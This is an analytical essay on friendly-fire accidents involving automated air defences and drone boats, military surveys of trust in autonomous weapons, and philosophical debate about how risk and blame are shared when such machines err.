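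Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the same investigation. The strikes launched at about 5 p.m. (times are in UTC, three hours behind local time). Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis then retaliated with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the captain of Gettysburg, who called his superiors to voice concern.

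TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the group's ships and aircraft shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. As the jets returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, although several F/A-18s were still in the air. The system showed two of them as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew came to believe it was facing anti-ship cruise missiles.

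Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., Gettysburg fired a missile at each of the two jets. The crew of the first watched the missile climb, assumed it was meant for a drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. The missile destroyed their aircraft. The second crew accelerated and waited with a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire.

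Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," and the group's lawyer, on the carrier, noticed friendly symbols where the supposed missile had been. But the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The delay left the third jet and any others nearby at risk for longer than necessary, though it didn't cause the first loss, since both missiles launched within about a minute.

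Several checks that should have prevented the mistake had failed at once. The ship's IFF had been breaking down intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing old data and sometimes not showing replies from aircraft. The sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

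The hidden IFF fault was in the aircraft in the Tornado case and in the ship's own system on Gettysburg. In both cases, people took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the contact, when it was caused by broken equipment. A crew can ask the carrier which aircraft are still flying, but it has much less reason to ask if it thinks its IFF works.

A person aboard Gettysburg decided to fire, so neither removing automatic launch nor following the usual advice to keep a human in the loop would have prevented the accident. The captain was in the loop, but his information was wrong and his team did not correct it.

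### The captain and the fleet's software

The Navy investigation concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither responsible nor prudent", though action at several levels could have prevented it. It judged the decision wrong given all the information available to him, and found that he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with his equipment and crew. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

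He was not responsible for the software fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". Another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That sum covers Aegis faults in general, so it does not show how serious the IFF fault was.

The captain and the software can both be to blame. More than 30 US warships took part in sustained combat in the region, and most did not shoot at friendly jets even though the fault was common across the fleet. This suggests that the fault alone was not enough to cause the shooting, and that something about this ship, its crew or that night made the fault far more dangerous. The evidence is weaker because the Navy has not published how many of those ships had a failed IFF while friendly jets and enemy missiles were in the air together.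 Gettysburg may have been the first to face that combination.

In its public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the strike group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The summary omits the IFF and Link 16 failures, so someone who read only that might not realize that other Aegis ships needed new software as well as better teamwork.

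Some senior officers accepted a share of the blame. Vice Adm. George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in the region, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. The Navy redacted much of the rest of the investigation, including the names of those it held accountable and their punishments, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone answered for leaving a known IFF problem unfixed for weeks. An accident investigation does not settle the moral and legal question of who ought to answer for such an error.

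### Decisions made decades earlier

Ding argues that investigators should look well before the final minutes, at how the military bought the software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials write detailed requirements, a contractor builds the system, and the people who will operate it try it near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found designers make 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

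Patriot fits this account well. The weaknesses of its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had shown up in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor told crews about it in training. In such cases, failing to act on a known problem matters more than the machine's complexity.

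Ding contrasts this explanation with two older theories. "Normal accident" theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, because the parts will eventually interact in ways nobody foresaw. The imaginary missile of 2003 is a good example. The other theory concerns "high-reliability organisations", such as nuclear submarine crews, which run dangerous machines with few accidents because they train hard and watch for problems. Hawley thinks Patriot units fell well short of that standard, and the Gettysburg investigation made similar criticisms of training and backup.

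Each theory implies a different remedy. If accidents are inevitable, armies should limit the damage any one failure can do, for example by making a battery pause after its first shot. If the problem is the organisation, they should train crews for longer and keep them together. If the problem is procurement, operators should test early versions while the software is still easy to change. The two Patriot shootdowns suggest that all three would have helped, so these cases can't show which deserves the most money.

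Ding also cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. Investigators found that the destroyer's touch-screen steering made mistakes more likely. The system's designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use machines, and sailors said afterwards that they overwhelmingly preferred physical controls. Ding cites Kessel Run as a success. This Air Force software team built its flight-planning program by repeatedly testing it with users. When the surge of flights out of Kabul in 2021 strained the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

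The four cases show that procurement can contribute to accidents, but they are too few to show how much. Most large American weapons of the period were developed through a waterfall process, and many of them have never shot down a friendly aircraft. Kessel Run's success was in a single 17-day operation, where mistakes would have left aircraft without fuel support rather than led to missiles being fired at them. A weapon updated that often would also have to be retested after each update.

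### Machines that hurt the people beside them

Accidents with these machines have endangered people standing next to them, as well as distant pilots such as those fired on over Kuwait and the Red Sea.

In October 2007, a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun at an army training centre at Lohatla, South Africa, swung out of its safe firing arc during an exercise, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Early press reports pointed to a possible computer fault, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon out of control. South Africa's defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. The cause remains disputed, so the accident is poor evidence about software, let alone AI. It is better evidence of the danger to people near such a gun, which can swing and fire faster than anyone can reach a switch and can kill soldiers who have made no mistake.

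Reuters reported in August 2025 that one of the US Navy's drone boats had stalled during a test off California and that another had struck it and vaulted over its deck. The Navy lost some equipment, but it might have lost sailors if the boats had been crewed. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but rescuers recovered him.

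An unnamed source familiar with the matter told Reuters that both drone-boat accidents resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. That is plausible, since each company can test its own part without testing how the parts work together. But the account does not come from a published investigation, and it leaves unclear how much of the blame belongs to the software and how much to the people.

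The towing accident also exposes a gap in the usual tests. A crew may think of a drone boat under tow as cargo because it is not on a mission, but if its engine can still respond to a command, the boat is as dangerous to them as it would be under way. A physical engine cut-off during towing, launching and repair would protect them even if the software malfunctioned. A mechanical stop on a gun offers similar protection by limiting where the gun can point, whatever its computer does, as long as someone checks the stop for wear.

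### What carries over to machine learning

Patriot and Aegis followed rules that programmers had written. Modern recognition software learns patterns from examples, so it may not repeat the particular mistakes of 2003. For example, a well-trained model might easily tell a descending Tornado from an anti-radiation missile.

Some of the causes had little to do with how the computer classified targets, and better classification would not remove them. An officer can still misunderstand what a switch will do in automatic mode, a crew can lose its radio link or belong to a group it has barely trained with, and a sensor can fail without triggering an alert.

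Machine learning could make a hidden sensor fault more dangerous. Suppose engineers train a model on recorded contacts in which every friendly aircraft has a working IFF transponder. The model will learn that a contact that doesn't reply is hostile, because that is always true in its training data. When a friendly aircraft's IFF fails, the model may classify it as hostile with high confidence. Engineers can reduce this risk by deleting some friendly replies from the training data, but only if they anticipate the fault.

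Accidents involving trained models would also be harder to investigate. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's classification criteria and found them too broad. A trained model contains no such list, so investigators would need the exact version of the software and a recording of its inputs, which they could alter one at a time to see what changed the output. Even with Patriot, the Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to determine the causes. An army that wants to learn from accidents with newer systems should therefore make those systems record their software version and inputs from the start.

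People also make this kind of mistake without automated systems. In March 2026, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to friendly fire, reportedly from a Kuwaiti pilot. No final findings have surfaced, so the reasons remain unknown, including whether a faulty IFF or data link misled the pilot. If the report is correct, these losses belong in any comparison between automated air defences and people, but not in a count of the automated systems' errors.

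### Why these investigations give no error rate

Hawley calculated that two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the main phase of the 2003 war (18%) were friendly fire. Ding gives three of 12 (25%) by adding the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Hawley's figure better measures Patriot's own mistakes, because the battery was the target in the third incident.

Neither percentage is the chance that Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft. That chance is the number of mistakes divided by the number of opportunities to make them, and those opportunities can be counted in several ways.

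| What counts as a use | Number | The two shootdowns as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A Patriot engagement by a US unit | 11 | 18% |
| A flight by a coalition aircraft | About 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| A flight that could have passed one Patriot unit | Up to about 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million, or more |

The last row multiplies 41,000 flights by the roughly 60 Patriot units in the theatre. The Defense Science Board reasons similarly when it puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The true number must be smaller because no aircraft flew past every unit, so the error rate per observation must be higher. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft the batteries tracked.

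A commander can use the 18% to see how often Patriot's targets turned out to be friends in this war. If the batteries had engaged 200 ballistic missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the share would have fallen to 1%, but pilots would have been no safer. A pilot would care more about the second row, though it is an average, and the risk was much higher for a flight that passed close to a battery than for one that never came near.

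Two accidents are also too few to give a precise rate. If the 11 engagements are treated as independent trials, the result is reasonably compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The true rate per flight could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to nearly four times that rate.

Less information is available for Gettysburg. That night, the strike group shot down four enemy weapons and Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets. Over the longer campaign, the Houthis tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times. The two mistaken shots are a third of the total if only that night is counted, but less than 1 percent if the whole campaign is. Neither rate measures how likely an Aegis ship is to fire on a returning jet, because the Navy has not published how many returning jets its ships tracked.

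Investigations are also bad at showing how much each fault contributed, because they begin with an accident and work backwards. Suppose investigators find a broken IFF before nine accidents out of ten. The fault is probably a major cause if the IFF is broken on only one ordinary day in a hundred, but if it is broken on nine ordinary days out of ten, it can't explain why the accidents happened when they did. The comparison with ordinary days matters for Gettysburg because its IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks without a shootdown.

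Militaries could collect much of the missing information without waiting for another accident. A battery or ship could log every friendly aircraft it tracks, every time its computer labels one as hostile, and every time a person corrects the label. The third F/A-18 near the Gettysburg is in the record only because the ship had just fired at two others. If the crew had targeted only that aircraft and noticed their mistake in time, the public would probably never have heard about it.

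## What soldiers say about working beside these machines

A platoon can leave behind a robot it doesn't trust. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expect soldiers to follow their lieutenant's attitude. If the lieutenant won't work with an armed robot, they think the unit will probably ignore it, use it as little as possible or leave it out of the fight, regardless of doctrine. A survey can reveal such reluctance before an army buys a robot, but most surveys are about machines that the respondents have rarely or never used, and some are about machines that don't exist.

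### Air strikes close to friendly troops

The best-known survey is about drones with a human pilot on the ground. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned American joint terminal attack controllers, who are authorised to call in air strikes, and joint fires observers, who supply target information. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) puts the number of respondents at about 450, while *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) reports about 500 surveys and interviews. The researchers found some respondents through other respondents, so the sample may not represent all controllers.

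The survey asked people to choose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios with different risks to the aircrew, the ground troops, the mission and civilians. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63% preferred one when the aircrew and the ground troops were both at high risk. In interviews, controllers chose one crewed A-10 attack aircraft over ten remotely piloted aircraft.

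Many controllers wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who flew low enough to be in danger too. Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A controller could be confident that a drone would hit the target and still want a crewed aircraft overhead. The survey could not establish how much confidence is needed for trust, perhaps because confidence in drones was still too low.

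Askonas and Howard, one of whom had directed air strikes in Iraq, blame unfamiliarity. On average, only 20% of the strikes respondents had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft. Respondents with more drone experience than average liked drones slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Those who had met or spoken to drone pilots more often than average were roughly twice as likely to prefer uncrewed aircraft, though a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. These results neither confirm nor rule out the prediction in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that troops will learn to trust drones.

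Fear of friendly fire from drones had little support in the record. Askonas and Howard found one documented case of a drone attacking US troops by mistake in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens by crewed aircraft. But crewed aircraft also made far more strikes. Anderson and colleagues put the drones' share of US Air Force strikes in the region at about 7% in 2015. If crewed aircraft had 36 friendly-fire incidents while making 93% of the strikes, drones that were equally dangerous per strike would have about three on average, and one or none about a quarter of the time. The record therefore gave controllers no obvious reason to fear drones more than crewed aircraft, but it doesn't show that drones are safer.

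Controllers' behaviour also seems to conflict with their answers. During the fighting in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of strikes by the Reaper, a large armed drone, were close enough to friendly forces to risk injuring them, and some were within 25 metres. Anderson and colleagues, who include drone pilots, think nobody would request such strikes from an aircraft they distrusted. But controllers have to choose from the aircraft available, and the Reaper's Hellfire missile has a smaller warhead than the bombs fighter jets typically carry. A controller who generally prefers crewed aircraft could sensibly choose the Reaper when the enemy is close to friendly forces.

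Anderson and colleagues also point out that a controller who calls a Reaper is talking to a human pilot. The survey is therefore evidence about trust in pilots who are out of danger, and only indirectly about AI. Troops who found it hard to trust a distant pilot might find software even harder to trust, but the survey didn't include a question about that.

### Australian trainees and four kinds of robot

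Galliott and Wyatt asked about autonomy in an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The trainees rated their willingness to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission" for each of four descriptions of "potentially lethal robots".

Only 3% of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the first robot, which needed a human operator for every function. That rose to 6% for the second, which was under human control but could perform some preprogrammed functions independently. About 87% were willing or somewhat willing to serve alongside the second robot, compared with about 52% for the third, which could decide how to use force in predefined areas without direct human oversight. The fourth could create and complete its own tasks in any environment without human input, learning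 from its mistakes.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a majority would not deploy with the fourth robot, but their figures support this only if unsure respondents count as refusals. About 47% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling (41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force), which is still enough to cause serious trouble in a platoon.

They also compare the third robot to a semi-autonomous weapon, but it chooses how to use force without direct oversight, which probably makes it an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition. On that reading, about half of these trainees would serve beside an autonomous weapon if it stayed within a set area.

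Human oversight probably explains much of the drop between the second robot and the third. What people disliked about the fourth is less clear, because its description also removed the fixed area, let the robot set its own tasks and implied that it would make mistakes. None of the descriptions gave an error rate or said how many soldiers the robot would save, and such details can change answers a lot. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 experiment in which the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and were more effective than remotely operated ones.

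Between 83% and 89% of the trainees also said that reducing harm to Australian personnel, allied personnel and civilians was important to their views, while fewer than 12% said the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants. Only 26.5% considered lower costs important. Among the risks, over 86% rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as important, and 83% rated safety as important.

Many trainees therefore valued these machines' main promise but would not deploy with the most autonomous one. These views are consistent because a robot could save soldiers overall while endangering those nearest to it. The survey had no question about whether Australia should own such a robot, so it can't show how many trainees would approve of other platoons using it.

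### What US officers weighed against autonomy

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Each officer read nine randomised descriptions of the technology, which combined nine features, such as its purpose, its precision and the number of soldiers it saved. The officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). They rated each description as a whole, so they couldn't call every feature important, as trainees can when they rate each benefit separately. Because the features varied at random, comparing the average ratings shows how much each feature affected trust.

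Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* and Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) appear to report the same survey, so they count as one piece of evidence. *Trust but Verify* presents the results as trust on the battlefield, while Lushenko presents them as trust in strategic decision-making. The survey question fits the battlefield interpretation better because it described technology that US Army forces were using for purposes such as strikes and intelligence collection.

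Lushenko reports average trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted back to the officers' original scale, some of the results were:

| Feature of the system | Average trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Control shared between human and machine | 3.7 |
| Fully autonomous | 3.4 |
| Highest precision | 3.8 |
| Lowest precision | 3.4 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 3.3 |
| Most civilian deaths | 2.9 |

The officers' average trust in even fully autonomous systems was slightly above 3, the neutral point. "Lukewarm" fits the averages better than Lushenko's description of the officers as sceptical. The figure for full autonomy covers harmless uses as well as strikes, and autonomy lowered trust more for strikes. The officers also trusted shared control more than fully manual operation.

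One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. No one else in the survey came much closer to endorsing the technology in general while having reservations about relying on it.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was more than a point lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. The number of soldiers saved had a smaller effect. International regulation raised trust by about 0.4 points compared with no regulation, and US regulation raised it by about as much. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia also had it.

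The sample was small, and Lushenko doesn't claim that it represents the US military. He also counts some results as significant at the 10% level, which about two of the survey's 20-odd comparisons would reach by chance. The evidence for the effects of civilian deaths, precision and full autonomy is much stronger, so those effects are unlikely to be due to chance.

A more important omission for soldiers working near these machines is the number of friendly soldiers the system would kill by mistake, which was not one of the nine features. An officer who read that a system saved 200 soldiers didn't learn whether it had shot ten others.

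### How much error they would accept

One of Lushenko's officers wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable, but precision and accuracy are different measures. The strict setting in the air-defence example would almost meet a 95% standard for precision, and it fired on only about one friend. A system could correctly identify about 95% of the same thousand contacts and still fire on 49 friends, if it caught all 20 enemies. An army that adopted the officer's number without asking which measure was meant could fire on about 50 times as many friends as it expected.

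Another officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. This rule is clear but hard to apply, because a commander can't count the soldiers who would have died without the machine. A commander with a more optimistic estimate of lives saved could accept more civilian deaths under this rule, even if the machine were no better.

Younger people may accept more mistakes from these machines. In November 2023, Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 American college students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI. The comparison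 partly supports this assumption, but the students differed from the officers in experience as well as age, and some may become more cautious after their first command.

The American students and the Australians answered different questions, so the Americans' trust and the Australians' reluctance don't show that Americans are more comfortable with autonomous weapons. Lushenko asked about trust in a technology with stated benefits, while Galliott and Wyatt asked about going into combat with a robot whose reliability they left open. Someone could rate their trust in the technology at 4 out of 5 and still be unwilling to go into combat with it.

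### Control and blame

Among the Australian trainees, 75.5% rated loss of human control as an important risk, while 59.4% said the same of accountability. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more trainees worried about a machine going out of control than about who would answer for it. Soldiers who advised US Army researchers on armed robots showed a similar priority by asking for emergency stops.

Fear of blame could still affect officers, who sign the orders. Lushenko found somewhat greater trust among those who endorsed congressional approval for military AI, and suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. The statistical evidence for the link is weak, and it doesn't show that fear of blame is the motive. An officer might want Congress involved because it could impose better rules.

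None of these surveys compared willingness to use the machine between a group told that the commander would take the blame and a group told that the manufacturer would. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran a related experiment on how a machine's autonomy changes the blame people assign to drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. But their respondents were members of the American public, who wouldn't face an inquiry themselves.

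### From answers to behaviour

A trainee can say no in a survey without consequences, but refusing to deploy with a unit could end a career, so many of the Australians who said they were unwilling would probably go. They might then keep the robot at a distance or override it constantly, which a question about deployment doesn't measure. Conversely, someone who says they trust a machine may switch it off after its first mistake.

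Laboratory evidence is another reason not to treat stated trust as a forecast of behavior. When military aviators worked with imperfect automation, the trust they reported didn't predict how much they used it.

The answers are also getting old. Controllers gave theirs in 2014 and 2015, the Australians in 2019 and the American officers in 2023, and both the machines and soldiers' experience of them have changed since. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers at staff college weighed largely similar factors, which suggests that his list isn't peculiar to Americans. But these officers are also unlikely to be standing next to a robot when it fires. Ukrainian infantry who have fought beside ground robots, or received supplies from them, would be much better placed to say what they would tolerate.

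An army could learn more by surveying the same platoon before and after a long exercise and recording how soldiers behaved around the robot during the exercise. Useful measures would be simple, such as how often they left the robot behind, how close they walked to it, and whether they waited for it to go first. The first survey would be worth repeating in other units only if its answers predicted what the soldiers did.

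## Which risks soldiers may be asked to bear, and who answers for a machine's error

A robot can save soldiers' lives overall while endangering the infantry beside it. That may be why many Australian trainees in a survey liked the potential benefits of such machines but would not deploy with the most autonomous one. The survey can't show whether an army would wrong those trainees by sending them anyway. Philosophers have debated similar questions, but mostly about drone pilots and enemy civilians.

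### A duty to use the machine

Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that commanders have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft when these can do a job as well as crewed ones. A commander needs a reason to order someone into danger, and has none if the danger contributes nothing to the mission. The simplest example is bomb disposal, where it is wrong to send a person if a robot can defuse the bomb just as well.

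The duty holds only if the machine does the job as well as the soldier and using it doesn't put anyone else at greater risk. When a pilot moves from a cockpit to a control room, no one else has to fly in the pilot's place. But when a robot replaces the scouts at the front of an attack, the infantry still have to walk behind it. If the robot misses ambushes that the scouts would have noticed, the commander has spared the scouts a needless risk but exposed the infantry to another. Strawser's principle applies to both groups, so it doesn't determine which of them the commander should protect.

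Paul Kahn objected to riskless warfare on the grounds that combatants may injure each other only while they put each other at risk. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think Strawser and other philosophers have answered him convincingly. The objection has little force against today's ground robots anyway, because their operators are often within range of the enemy.

### What counts as a fair share of risk

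Simpson and Müller defend weapons that choose their own targets, provided that these redistribute risk fairly. They start from a thought experiment by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would halve everyone's risk, reducing expected deaths to 20. A second would nearly eliminate the risk for 19 million people by raising it fivefold, to 1 in 100,000, for the other million. Expected deaths would fall to 11. Lenman's principle rules out the second policy because anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person affected and be able to justify the risk to each of them.

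A policy that eliminates a risk for half the population and halves it for the rest is unequal, but everyone gains. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could work like this, with the attacker's soldiers out of danger and the enemy's civilians safer than they would be if human soldiers attacked. Their two conditions are that the civilians' risk must be lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows.

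These conditions allow some malfunctions. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that morality requires of a machine its "tolerance level", and compare it with the standard for a bridge. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such floods would take money that could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, they argue that using a weapon that wrongly attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants could be permissible if it met both conditions.

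The comparison with human soldiers depends on how often the army attacks. If a robot halves the risk to civilians in each raid, but the army launches three times as many raids because no soldiers will die, the total risk to civilians rises by half. Simpson and Müller accept that such weapons might make war too likely, but treat this as a separate objection. It seems better to include it in the comparison, since civilians care about their total risk, not their risk per raid.

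A weapon can also make civilians safer on average while putting some of them in more danger. Simpson and Müller suggest that robots could patrol areas held by Islamic State and attack pickup trucks with guns mounted on the back. Civilians as a whole might be safer, but a plumber who carries pipes on a pickup would be in more danger than before. By Lenman's principle, the army would have to justify the weapon to the plumber too.

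### When the infantry lose and others gain

Simpson and Müller's test protects enemy civilians and does not cover the attacker's own infantry. In this hypothetical unit, robots take over most of the scouting but sometimes endanger the soldiers behind them:

| Group | Risk of becoming a casualty without robots | Risk with robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scouts | 10% each | 1% each |
| 20 infantry | 2% each | 4% each |
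| Expected casualties | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Casualties fall by about a third, but the infantry's risk doubles. If the test for civilians also applied to soldiers, the army could not use the robots. That test is probably too strict for soldiers, because commanders routinely order one platoon to hold a position so that others can withdraw, and an army that never did so could hardly fight.

It still matters which soldiers become less safe. In this example, the scouts started out in the most danger, and the highest risk anyone faces falls from 10% to 4%. The robots would be much harder to justify if they protected people further back by making the soldiers with the most dangerous job even less safe.

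It also matters whether the same soldiers always end up worse off. If soldiers rotated between the jobs, spending a third of their fights as scouts and the rest as infantry, each one's average risk would fall from 4.7% to 3%. The army could then justify the robots to every soldier in the unit. Without rotation, it can only tell the infantry that somebody else is safer. But soldiers who keep changing jobs may do each one less well.

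The condition that risk be as low as the technology allows readily applies to soldiers too. If keeping the infantry 50 metres further from the robot brought their risk back to 2%, nobody would lose, and the commander would need a good reason not to do it. Keeping them closer could be justified if the extra distance would slow the attack, but not if it would only save a little money.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues say the people exposed to such a weapon's risks include maintenance staff, supply staff, and ground troops who are near it but don't control it. They want those affected to deliberate on how much risk to tolerate, but admit that it is hard to say who should take part worldwide. Choosing participants should be easier within one army, as long as they include infantry and not only the officers who want the machine.

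### Consent, orders and civilians

Volunteers accept danger when they join, but they don't agree to serve beside a particular machine with an unknown error rate. Conscripts haven't agreed even to the danger. This lack of consent isn't enough to rule out robots, because soldiers don't approve each new shell or helicopter either.

But the lack of consent removes a safeguard. A factory worker who thinks a machine is dangerous can resign, and an employer who loses enough workers will have to fix it. A soldier who refuses a lawful order to advance beside a robot may face a court-martial. Since soldiers can't quit, the army should have to show that the robot is safe enough, instead of waiting for them to prove that it isn't.

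Shifting risk to civilians is harder to defend than shifting it between soldiers. Some military ethicists would let soldiers protect themselves with tactics that endanger the other side's civilians, but Simpson and Müller reject this. By their test, an army may not use a robot that saves five soldiers but adds one civilian death, although an American officer in Lushenko's survey would have accepted that trade. One point in favour of their position is that soldiers have armour, weapons and training, while civilians usually have none of these. Taken literally, however, their test would also forbid a robot that saved a hundred soldiers and raised the risk to civilians by one in a million, which is difficult to accept.

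### Can anyone fairly answer for the machine?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could kill wrongfully in cases where no one could fairly be held responsible. He imagined an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The designers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose this target. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to answer for each wrongful killing, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

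Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who understand too little to be fully responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller argue that the comparison undermines his case, because nobody doubts that the adults who arm the children are responsible for the killings. Likewise, someone who lets a learner take a car out alone can't use the learner's inexperience as an excuse. If a machine is unpredictable, that is a reason to blame the people who sent it into battle.

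In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman reaches a similar conclusion from command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for how their forces use violence. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. Schieman argues that Green's leaders share the blame because they left him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only legitimate targets. A commander who keeps using a robot after repeated reports that it mistakes friends for enemies would be at fault in the same way.

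This reply works well when there were warnings, but less well when a machine passed demanding tests, stayed within its limits and still killed the wrong person. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such a death, as with the bridge. That seems right, provided that the tests were as demanding as they should have been and someone checked that the machine met the required standard.

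Criminal law leaves a wider gap in responsibility than morality does. Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative* that an accident is not a war crime when the people involved had no intent or knowledge. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doesn't see this as a special problem for autonomous weapons, because a human soldier who kills civilians by accident commits no war crime either. Bo replies that neither gap is inevitable, and that investigators should look at the errors of the whole system of people and machines. This is the better approach for friendly fire, since an accidental attack on one's own side is not normally a war crime. An army can still punish negligence or relieve an officer of command, but to do so it needs to know whose decisions contributed to the error.

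### When the nearest operator takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the impact of a crash. Unlike Sparrow, who worries that nobody will be answerable, Elish worries that the wrong person will be.

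Devitt (2022) expects society to punish operators after accidents, but not the people who build, buy and maintain their systems. Devitt calls these operators "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the military has put in an impossible position. In Devitt's account, people deserve blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. A drone operator whose link has dropped can't intervene. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado didn't understand the situation, because their screen showed a missile. The captain of the Gettysburg is a harder case, because the Navy found his decision imprudent even with the information he had.

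How much an operator could have done about a machine's error depends on details of the equipment. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because the pilot's accompanying drones have classified it as military. They argue that liability should depend on how the person and the machine interacted. A pilot who had a clear picture and thirty seconds to study it bears far more responsibility than one who received only coordinates.

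Devitt proposes asking operators, while a system is still in development, who they think is responsible for each decision. If the operator names the commander, the commander names the manufacturer and the manufacturer names the operator, the army has found a problem before anyone gets hurt. The answers can reveal people who would take the blame for decisions they don't know are theirs, but they won't settle who is really responsible.

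### Soldiers as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating soldiers who work with AI like the handlers of military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind and knows that it may disobey, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. If the handler takes off the muzzle and the dog bites the wrong person, the handler is responsible. Wood thinks the handler of an autonomous weapon should be responsible for what it does in the same way, which would close the responsibility gap that worries Sparrow.

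In return, handlers would get much more control than most operators have now. They would help train the AI and try to trick it, so that they learn where it fails. They could halt a strike they thought too dangerous. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in how to retrain the system.

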